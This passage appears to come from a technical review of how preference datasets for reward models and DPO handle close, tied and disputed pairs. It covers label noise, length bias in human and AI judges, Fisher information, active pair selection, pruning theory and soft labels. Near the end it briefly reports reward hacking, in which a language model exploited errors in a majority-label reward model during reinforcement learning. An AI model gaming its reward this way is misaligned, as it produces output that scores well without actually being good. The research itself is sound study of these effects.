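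Another problem is that the derivation assumes the higher-reward response is always labeled as preferred. In real data, the lower-reward response sometimes gets that label. If this happens with probability 1 − p, the training loss equals the expected loss on average, so using single labels adds random variation to the loss without biasing it.

The other problem is that the formula compares the values of the losses, while training depends on their slopes. At a tie, the loss is 0.69 whichever response is labelled as preferred, so the squared difference is zero. The expected loss has a slope of zero there, but a single label still pushes the model one way or the other with a weight of 0.5. Measured by slope, near ties are the noisiest pairs, which supports Djuhera and colleagues' point about signal and noise. Lin and colleagues did train better models on filtered data, but this derivation is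 a poor explanation of why.

### How much the noise costs

Random pushes mostly cancel when there are many of them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clear pairs and 1,000 exact ties that all bear on the same feature of a response, and the model is still undecided about every pair. Each label then pushes with a strength of 0.5. The clear labels all push in the same direction, for a total of 500, while the labels on the ties typically leave a net push of about 16 in a random direction. With ten pairs of each kind, the totals are 5 and 1.6, so the noise matters more in small datasets and for features that few pairs contain.

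Ties also use compute and take up room in each training batch. If a developer can train on only 6,000 pairs, choosing clear pairs over exact ties makes sense even if the ties do no harm. The benefit of removing ties is less obvious when there are no other pairs to replace them.

An experiment in *PLC-DPO* (2026) suggests that ties can hurt results in practice. The method estimates separately whether each pair is a tie or has a flipped label, and it weakens the update for likely ties. The researchers replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs whose scores were exactly equal. At 30%, their method scored 68.5 and the competing method RE-PO scored 51.6. Both had lost the same number of informative pairs, so the gap must come from how the methods train, but some of it may be unrelated to ties because the methods also differ in other ways.

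Most filters, however, remove pairs with a small measured gap rather than only exact ties, and the measurement may be too coarse to show a real difference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had people compare responses that already had helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. When the two ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. A filter on the rating gap would remove all of these pairs. Even when a close comparison is correct, how much a model can learn from it depends on what the model already knows.

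### Errors that lean one way

The argument for removal is much stronger if errors favour one kind of response. Suppose raters add 1 to the reward of whichever response is longer, and define the margin as the longer response's reward minus the shorter one's. The longer response then wins 73% of exact ties instead of 50%. If the shorter response is better by 0.5, the longer one appears better by 0.5. The bias reverses all comparisons in which the shorter response is better by less than 1, and no others. At a true margin of 3, the longer response's share of the votes rises only from 95% to 98%.

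More data won't cancel this error. A model trained on such labels learns that length itself is worth 1, which is most misleading for close pairs.

AI judges also favour longer responses on pairs that humans call ties. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges released in 2024 and 2025 with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. When the human called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A Bradley–Terry model trained on verdicts that split 68.7 to 31.3 would learn a margin of about 0.8 in favour of the longer response, on pairs where the human saw no difference. Only one annotator labelled each pair (with a later review), so some of these ties may be mistakes.

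People may also favor longer answers, though the evidence is less clear. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators comparing outputs of different quality chose the better one 66.9% of the time. The researchers then regenerated the lower-quality outputs for 300 comparisons to reverse which output was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance is associated with length. They note that this may not be a bias, since longer outputs can be better because they contain more. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that long, confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes even when the information in both answers is of similar quality.

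Training methods that cope with random label errors can fail when the errors are one-sided. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after flipping labels either at random or to favour shorter responses. When at least 20% of the pairs were flipped to favour shorter responses, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. The flips were not limited to small-margin pairs, so the experiment shows that one-sided errors are a distinct problem but does not show that a margin filter would solve it.

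A filter can help only if its scorer doesn't share the bias. Suppose the scorer also adds 1 to the longer response's score, and the filter removes pairs with an absolute margin below 0.5. A true tie gets a margin of 1 and stays in the dataset, with a label that probably favours the longer response. A pair in which the shorter response is better by 1 gets a margin of 0 and is removed. The filtered data then train the model to favour longer responses even more than the full data would. UltraFeedback is vulnerable to this because GPT-4's ratings determine both the label and the rating gap.

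Adding more judges may not fix the problem. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best judges agreed with each other but disagreed with the human label on 8.9% of comparisons. In 57% of those cases, the judges preferred one response and the human had called a tie.

### Memorized votes

Close pairs can also do harm if a model memorizes their labels. In the example with 55 labels against 45, the pushes balanced because the model treated 100 similar pairs alike. But each real pair usually has only one label, and a large model that sees the pair several times can memorize that label. The loss on a near tie then keeps falling as the model moves the two scores further apart in the direction of that one label. To separate them, the model has to rely on some incidental difference between the responses, such as an unusual word. Memorizing a clear pair also makes the model too confident,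 but usually in the right direction.

Collecting enough votes to prevent this would be expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes 97 annotations to estimate the vote share on an evenly split pair to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and 35 for a pair with a 90–10 split.

Reward models do memorize. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models trained on the same data a second time. The models repeated the whole dataset, so the report doesn't show that close pairs caused the collapse. DPO may be less prone to the problem over short runs. When Deng and colleagues trained for two passes on pairs with near-zero margins, the loss levelled off well above the loss on other pairs, which suggests that the model had not memorized most of the labels.

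When memorization is a risk, developers can stop training after one epoch or change a pair's label instead of removing the pair. Cohere's team gave tied pairs in its most trusted data a target of 0.5, which means each response should win half the time. The loss on such a pair is lowest at a margin of zero, so a model that memorizes it learns that the responses are equally good. Changing the label this way works only for pairs that someone has already identified as ties.

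## The argument for keeping close comparisons

A single label on a close pair can be good evidence of the margin, or how far apart the two responses are in quality, even though it is poor evidence of which one is better. Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's Fisher information about the margin is highest when the two responses are exactly tied, so a margin filter removes the most informative labels first. Whether this matters in practice depends on how often labels on close pairs are wrong and how much the two responses differ.

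### What one label reveals about the margin

Take a pair with a true margin Δ, so that a rater picks response A with probability p = σ(Δ). When the model's margin is also Δ, a label for A pushes it up with a weight of 1 − p, and a label for B pushes it down with a weight of p. The Fisher information is the average squared push:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

With n labels on similar pairs, the standard error of the estimated margin is roughly 1/√(n × p(1 − p)).

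| True margin | Chance that a rater picks A | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

Near ties produce noisy updates, but they are still informative because training also corrects a wrong margin fastest there. If the model's margin is off by 0.5 at a tie, the average correction is about 25% of the standard deviation of a single update. That ratio falls to 15% at p = 0.9 and 5% at p = 0.99.

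Large-margin pairs alone give a poor estimate of the reward's scale. Suppose 100 pairs all have a true margin of 5, so raters pick the better response 99.3% of the time. There is a 51% chance that all 100 labels agree. If they do, the loss keeps falling as the model raises the margin, and nothing in the data distinguishes a margin of 5 from one of 50. One contrary label would give an estimate of log(99/1), or 4.6, and two would give 3.9. The estimate therefore depends on one or two labels, which could easily be mistakes. By contrast, 100 labels on pairs with a true margin of 0.2 usually give an estimate within 0.4 of the true value.

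### What label errors cost

Now suppose that random errors flip a share ε of the labels. The recorded label names A with probability

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

A small rise in the margin changes q at a rate of (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), and a single label has a variance of q(1 − q). The information is the square of the first divided by the second:

(1 − 2ε)²p²(1 − p)² / [q(1 − q)].

For a clear pair with p = 0.9 and 2% of labels flipped, q is 0.884 and the information is 0.073. For a tie, the formula reduces to (1 − 2ε)²/4. A label on a tie therefore provides 0.16 with 10% flips, more than twice as much as the label on the clear pair, but only 0.01 with 40% flips. The two labels are equally informative when errors flip about 23% of the labels on ties.

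A flip rate of 40% is very high, equivalent to tossing a coin for 80% of the labels and recording the rater's real choice for the rest. Careful raters also split almost evenly on close pairs, so the near-chance agreement between GPT-4 and the original labels on those pairs cannot be used to estimate the flip rate. A better sign is how quickly the votes move away from 50% as the margin grows. At a margin of 0.5, careful raters pick the better response 62% of the time, but with 40% flips the recorded share is only 52%.

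So the case for keeping close pairs turns on how fast errors rise towards ties. The table compares three patterns.

| True margin | No flips | 10% flips at every margin | Flips of 40%, 20%, 2% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.0007 | 0.005 |

Careless labeling errors that are equally likely on all pairs make close pairs relatively more valuable. Without label flips, a tie carries 25 times as much information as a pair with a margin of 4.6. With 10% flips on all pairs, it carries about 250 times as much, because almost every contrary label on a very clear pair is a mistake, and the rare genuine contrary votes that would indicate the size of the margin can't be distinguished from the flips. In the last column, where errors rise steeply as the margin shrinks, the most informative pairs have moderate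 margins, and a filter that removes ties loses little information.

The formula assumes that the developer knows the flip rate at every margin. A developer who does can build it into the loss, as −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)], and then even a tie with 40% flips adds a little information. Removing that pair would save compute but could not improve the estimate. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) cites work by Chowdhury and colleagues on DPO losses that correct for random flips in this way. The standard loss has no such correction, and a developer with one label per pair can hardly estimate the rates. For example, a 52% vote share could come from a margin of 0.5 with 40% flips or a margin of 0.1 with no flips.

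### Close pairs with little or much to compare

All these figures concern the margin of one pair. A developer wants a model that scores new responses, so the more useful quantity is the information about how much each feature of a response is worth. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information about the weights as a matrix,

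I = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ,

where the sum runs over the pairs and x lists the differences between the two responses' features. The factor p(1 − p) favours close votes. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with an obvious winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about the ability of either. The factor x xᵀ favours responses that differ. If the responses are identical, x is zero, and the label contains no information about any weight even though the vote is as close as possible.

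This changes which pairs are best. Suppose the two responses in a pair differ in only one feature, which has a true weight of 1. The margin then equals the difference in that feature.

| Difference in the feature | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the margin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| Information about the feature's weight | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

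The most informative comparison here has a margin of about 2.4, where 92% of raters agree. A filter that removed every comparison with a margin below 0.2 would lose almost no information.

Close pairs are far more valuable when the responses differ in several ways that cancel out. Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 1, and one response is ahead by 3 on accuracy but behind by 3 on brevity, so the margin is zero. If the weight of brevity is known, the information about the weight of accuracy is 3² × 0.25 = 2.25, five times the best value in the table. If the same response were ahead by 3 on both features, the margin would be 6 and the information would be roughly a hundredth as large. Lopsided pairs like this can show that people value both accuracy and brevity, but only balanced pairs can be used to estimate precisely how much brevity people would give up for accuracy.

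A margin filter drops pairs whose responses score about the same, whether the responses are near-synonyms, such as "cheerful" and "joyful", or differ in ways that balance out. A developer who also measured how different the responses are, for example by the distance between their internal representations in a language model, could drop the near-synonyms and keep the balanced pairs.

### Large updates are not always informative

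Qi and colleagues give two arguments for keeping pairs with small implicit margins. These pairs get more weight in the DPO update, and the model is more uncertain about them, as measured by entropy, which peaks at one bit when the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning. The two arguments favor the same pairs only when margins are positive. As the margin drops below zero, entropy falls again while the weight keeps rising, and their procedure favors the pairs with more weight.

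The table shows why this is risky. It assumes that the scorer's margins are correct and that errors flip 2% of labels.

| Margin of the chosen response | Weight in the update | Entropy in bits | Share of such labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 75% |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 29% |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.1% |

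The largest updates come from the pairs that the scorer rates as mislabelled, and if the scorer is right, most of the extreme ones are mislabelled. Fisher information avoids this problem because it averages over both possible labels instead of using the one the rater gave. A pair on which the model strongly favours one response therefore counts as uninformative, even if the unlikely label would cause a large update.

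The scorer may also be wrong, and then the same pairs are the most useful ones in the dataset. A reward model trained mostly on safety data might give the command for killing a Python process a 5% chance of beating the warning, when 95% of programmers would choose it. On average, a label on this pair pushes the model in the right direction with a strength of 0.90, compared with 0.05 for a pair the model considers a tie when the true share is 55%. Fisher information doesn't capture this difference because it describes small corrections to a model that is already nearly right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, raises the related concern that methods that choose comparisons by their information often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and researchers have not fully studied how good these are.

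Qi and colleagues' formula for the update has a second factor, which their argument omits. It measures how strongly a change in the model's parameters moves the margin, and it plays the same role as the feature differences in Shen and colleagues' matrix. This factor is small when two responses share nearly all their words, so a pair with a weight of 0.5 can still produce a tiny update.

### Choosing which pairs to label

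The theory of optimal design studies how to get the most information from a limited number of observations. For paired comparisons, the best choice of pairs depends on the unknown values that the comparisons are meant to reveal, a difficulty that *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) describes as local optimality. Recent methods for language models therefore often work in rounds. They train a reward model on the labels so far, use it to choose new pairs, collect labels on those, and train again.

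Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs. At every round they drew 500 prompts and picked between 125 and 1,000 comparisons to label. One method chose the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, and another chose those with the largest predicted margins. Both did worse than D-optimal design, which chooses the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the information matrix and so favours a combination of close predictions and varied feature differences. The result held for responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. But the labels came from existing reward models, so the experiment provides little evidence about human mistakes on close pairs.

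Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a stronger case for near ties. Their aim is to find the better response in every pair with as few labels as possible. D-optimal design looks at the width of the confidence interval around each margin, but a wide interval is harmless if it lies entirely above zero. Their method instead asks for labels on the pair with the largest value of

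confidence width − |estimated margin|,

where the width is measured from the centre of the interval to its edge. It stops spending labels on a pair once the interval excludes zero. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their analysis gives about 10,000 labels for a method that spreads labels evenly and 200 for theirs.

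In the same analysis, the number of labels needed to settle a pair is proportional to 1/margin², so halving the margin quadruples the number of labels. By the usual normal approximation, it takes about 380 labels to establish the winner with 95% confidence at a margin of 0.2, but only about 9 at a margin of 2.2. Zhao and Jun have to assume that no pair is an exact tie, since no number of labels would settle one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes the complementary point that a reward with large margins is easier to learn.

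Zhao and Jun also tested their method on the human labels in HH-RLHF. They trained only a final reward layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, choosing 50 pairs at a time. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated margins lagged at first but eventually came close to matching their method. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little. The early lag makes sense because a model trained on few labels cannot yet tell which pairs are close. The later results suggest that close pairs were still useful despite human errors in labeling them, at least for predicting other labels from the same dataset.

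Information about the reward is also useful only if it improves the final language model. Han and colleagues study how to choose pairs for DPO and judge each choice by the quality of that model. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the model falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs only through one information matrix. The resulting criterion favours comparisons that give precise estimates of the parameters with the most influence on the final model. A close pair can therefore be informative about the reward but of little use, for example if it concerns a kind of response that the model would almost never write.

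These methods mostly choose pairs before anyone labels them, when each label costs money. A filter usually runs after labeling, so dropping a pair saves only compute. A filter on signed margins also uses the label to decide which pairs to drop, and it removes contrary votes more often than agreeing ones. Choosing pairs by absolute margin doesn't distort the vote shares in this way.

### Hard examples in the theory of data pruning

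Research on image classifiers had already addressed a similar question. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Random examples are labelled using the true boundary, and the classifier learns from the subset that remains after pruning. Examples near the boundary are hard and those far from it are easy. Keeping the hard examples works best when data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, and keeping the easy ones works best when data are scarce. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, which a classifier with little data has yet to learn, while hard examples help it place the boundary more precisely. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

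Learning a linear reward from preference pairs has the same structure. The feature differences are the input, the winner is the class, and a near tie lies close to the boundary. Sorscher and colleagues' teacher, however, never makes a mistake, so even a label right beside the boundary shows which side the example is on. With one feature and such labels, ten well-chosen examples can locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original range, because each one halves the remaining range. A Bradley–Terry rater chooses almost at random near the boundary. The theory therefore supports keeping difficult pairs with reliable labels, such as a multiplication that a calculator can check, much more than it supports keeping near ties.

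Results from training on mathematics fit this interpretation. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used reinforcement learning on school maths problems with checkable answers. Training on the 10% of problems a model failed most often raised accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points across three models, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest 10%. "Hard" here means that the model has a low success rate on the problem, and the correct answer is never in dispute.

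Pruning also requires a good measure of difficulty. Sorscher and colleagues modelled a poor measure as a scorer whose boundary is at an angle to the true boundary, so examples near one can be far from the other. With plenty of data and an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the examples brought no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable when 30% of the data or less remains. Pre-trained models may tolerate more pruning. In one experiment by Sorscher and colleagues, a pre-trained image model did as well with a tenth of CIFAR-10 as with all of it.

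Later theory allows for an imperfect labeller. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) take the training labels from a boundary that differs from the true one. The labels are wrong only in the wedge between the two boundaries, so errors are most common on close examples, much as when raters have a consistent bias towards long answers. With plentiful data and an excellent scorer, it is best to keep the hard examples if the labeller is excellent and the easy ones if the labeller is poor. They also simulated the four combinations of scarce or plentiful data and good or poor labels, comparing different amounts of hard examples with the full dataset. Using all the data gave the lowest error in every case except plentiful data with good labels, where pruning did better.

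*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) calculates how many examples to keep. When the labels have no errors and there are far more examples than features, the best subset is about 2N hard examples, where N is the number of features. For a reward model with 2,000 features, that would be about 4,000 pairs. The best subset leaves out examples almost exactly on the boundary, even though their labels are correct, and including them raises the error by about 16%. The comparison with full-data training uses a squared loss, so the model keeps adjusting to examples it already classifies correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss gives such pairs little weight, so removing them would probably help less. When data are scarce, it is best to keep the easiest 54% if the scorer is accurate, and everything if it is poor.

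Dohmatob also studies numeric labels, such as ratings, with random noise added. With an accurate scorer, plentiful data and unbiased noise, using all the data is optimal. If the labeller instead gives weight to something irrelevant, keeping only a small share of the easiest examples can be best.

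## Pairs on which human raters disagree

Raters may disagree because they want different things, as with the short and long answers about wine stains, and then neither label is wrong. The arguments so far cover only contrary votes that are due to chance or error. A split vote can come from a near tie, careless raters, a prompt that people read in different ways, or a difference in taste.

All these cases produce similar votes, but asking people again would distinguish some of them. The table applies when 60% of all votes go to one response.

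| Source of the 60–40 split | Same person repeats their choice | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Near tie: everyone picks the first response 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| Carelessness: everyone prefers the first response, but 80% of votes are coin tosses | 52% | 52% |
| Unclear prompt: people read it in two ways and stick to their reading | 100% | 52% |
| Different tastes: 60% want one thing and 40% another | 100% | 52% |

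Careless raters would also misjudge pairs with an obvious winner, so such pairs could be used to identify them. If the prompt's wording caused the disagreement, rewriting the prompt would end it.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those Nvidia left out of the public version, with three to five raters each. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if raters favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

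They then read samples by hand and sorted the disagreements into ten categories. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
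| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing because of a possible danger | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model may be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether there is a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

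One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and neither is wrong. The mix of reasons for disagreement depends on the prompts. MultiPref has many disputes about refusals because it includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, while HelpSteer2 raters had to flag unsafe content under its guidelines.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. The table supports this only in part, because it records how the responses differed, and a careless vote on the necklace pair would also look like a dispute about length. To check the categories, three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

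Strength of preference is better evidence that raters are really divided. Raters had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. So in about seven of ten diverging MultiPref pairs, only one side had a significant preference. Some of those could be fairly clear pairs that one or two raters misjudged.

In a later paper, *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical that the votes express preferences at all. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They accept that many comparisons with a clear quality difference measure something stable, but are concerned about value-laden or ambiguous judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

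### Asking the same person twice

Few preference datasets include repeat judgments of the same pair by the same rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study, includes some. Its participants compared two answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

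| Original judgment | Same side on the repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers judged the "slightly better" ratings too inconsistent to use, so they fitted and tested their reward model on only the 291 "much better" pairs, out of 673 pairs with a preference. The model's 72.8% accuracy therefore applies only to strong preferences.

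The case for dropping the other pairs is weak. The two rates differ by 15 percentage points, but with so few repeats the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, and all the judgments come from ten people. The 58.6% rate is also further above chance than it looks, because participants could answer "about the same". They did so 18% of the time in the main data, and someone answering at random in those proportions would pick the original side only 41% of the time.

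Even if ties are ignored, 58.6% is the agreement expected from people who pick their usual favourite 71% of the time, since 0.71² + 0.29² is about 0.59. By the same calculation, people pick their usual favourite 85% of the time on the "much better" pairs. A label that is right 71% of the time is still informative. If the variation is the ordinary chance that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, it even carries more Fisher information about the margin than a label that is right 85% of the time.

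Ghafouri and colleagues analysed repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference to report. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases, the researchers thought the person had formed a view on the spot. One example was a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

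The researchers selected these 44 cases for having a gap of at least 15 points, so they show that large reversals happen but not how often. The cases also concern scores rather than choices, and someone who gives a reply 60 one day and 85 the next may still prefer it to the alternative both times.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful prompts are, the majority label flipped on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the filter shifts the labels towards the views of the raters who remain.

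Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat ratings don't reveal when raters interpret a question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. Better instructions might end that disagreement, but they would not change a rater's preference for short answers.

### What datasets do with split votes

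The rules for split votes differ a good deal between datasets.

| Dataset | Raters per pair | What the rules drop | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Three, plus two more after a large disagreement | Ratings outside the closest three, and pairs whose helpfulness ratings still differ by more than 2 points | Combined ratings for each response |
| HelpSteer3 | Three to five | Votes outside the closest three, pairs on which those three differ by more than 2 points, and pairs that any rater called invalid | The average of three votes, rounded |
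| MultiPref | Four | Nothing because of disagreement | All four votes, with ties and strengths |

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used ratings on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Their last step was to drop samples on which raters differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. They chose this limit as a compromise because raters can differ through individual preference as well as misunderstanding. Over the whole process, they and their contractor excluded about half of all annotations, including those from raters who often disagreed with others.

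For the successor dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked for direct comparisons on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They exclude large disagreements because these suggest that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something. The rule therefore treats a divided public and a careless rater in the same way. Three invented sets of votes show how it works:

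- −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −2, −2 and −1, with a rounded average of −2. The pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the first response, with no sign that two people disagreed.
- −2, −1 and 2. The votes span 4 points, so the pair disappears.
- −1, 1 and 1. The average rounds to 0. The public dataset includes the pair as a tie, but the researchers did not train their reward models on ties.

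The two larger splits could come from the same population. Whether the pair is removed or counted as a clear win depends partly on how many people voted.

These rules also raise the published agreement figures. In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.706 before the final step to 0.791 after it. HelpSteer3 reports 0.890 for the votes that were kept. When Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded HelpSteer2 annotations, agreement was 0.389, although they measured it on the difference between two ratings, which is noisier than a single rating.

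Filtering by strength of preference is also difficult because raters use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3, votes on general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" in either direction, while votes on multilingual prompts, whose raters came from a different contractor, cluster near zero. HelpSteer3 suggests that the contractor for the other prompts may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A filter that kept only strong preferences would remove a larger share of the multilingual data, possibly only because the contractors trained their raters differently.

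Datasets with AI labels usually lack the separate votes needed to identify disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge chose a winner on 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed (73.1%). When people were divided over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If such a judge supplies the labels, they will consistently favour one side of a human disagreement.

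### A 60–40 split under different rules

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs that differ only in length. 60% of the population prefers the short answer, 40% prefers the long one, and everyone is sure of their preference. The correct Bradley–Terry margin in favour of the short answer is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The table shows what a reward model would learn under several rules.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Labels for the short answer | Learned margin |
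|---|---|---|---|
| One random vote per pair | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Three votes, drop the pair unless all agree | 28% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Majority of the whole population | 100% | 100% | No limit |

Dropping split pairs removes 72% of the data here and triples the margin. The remaining pairs look unanimous, although their labels come from the same divided population as those of the removed pairs. In this example, HelpSteer2's procedure has the same effect as a majority vote of five raters, because if the first three disagree, two more rate the pair, and the three ratings closest to each other always come from the majority.

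Collecting more votes makes the overconfidence worse if the developer keeps only the majority's choice. With enough raters, every label favours the short answer, and the loss keeps falling as the model raises the margin. The labels then leave out the 40% of raters who disagreed, even though the developer paid to measure that share precisely.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the vote share. The loss weights each of the two possible labels by its share of the votes, like the expected loss in Lin and colleagues' argument. If 60% of the votes favor one response, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. A model that memorizes this label predicts the 60/40 split, whereas memorizing one person's vote would push its prediction toward certainty.

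Labels from only a few raters are still noisy, because the raters can all agree by chance. These errors average out over similar pairs, as errors in single votes do.

Fang and colleagues compared soft and majority labels using the same 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench and on PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

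| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-Preference accuracy | PPE-Preference Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |

Soft labels made little consistent difference to accuracy, and training with them on MultiPref lowered RewardBench accuracy by four points. They did improve the predicted probabilities. The model trained on MultiPref majority labels was so overconfident that its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% guess, even though it picked the right response more than half the time.

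The choice between majority and soft labels also mattered in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model and scored its answers with a separate, stronger reward model. The scores soon fell under the majority-label reward model, which they attribute to reward hacking, meaning that the language model exploited errors in the reward. They report no such quick decline under the soft-label reward model.

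Even with a well-calibrated reward, RLHF does not give the minority what it wants. If people prefer the short answer to the long one 60–40, the reward margin Δ is about 0.41. RLHF multiplies the odds of the short answer by exp(Δ/β), which is almost sixty at β = 0.1, so the language model would nearly always write short answers.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a set of reward functions instead of one. The set is calibrated if the share of functions that favour a response matches the share of raters who do. For the wine stain pair, six out of ten functions would favour the short answer. Each function yields a language model with a coherent point of view, and the method does not require a record of which rater cast which vote. The paper proves that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average calibration error that the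 developer will accept.

### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model is poor at identifying pairs that divide raters. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identify divided pairs, meaning those on which people have strong and opposite preferences. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. Random guessing would score 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes in MultiPref scored 0.458, and one trained on every individual vote scored 0.438. A margin filter based on these models would therefore be slightly more likely to remove a pair on which raters agree than a divided one.

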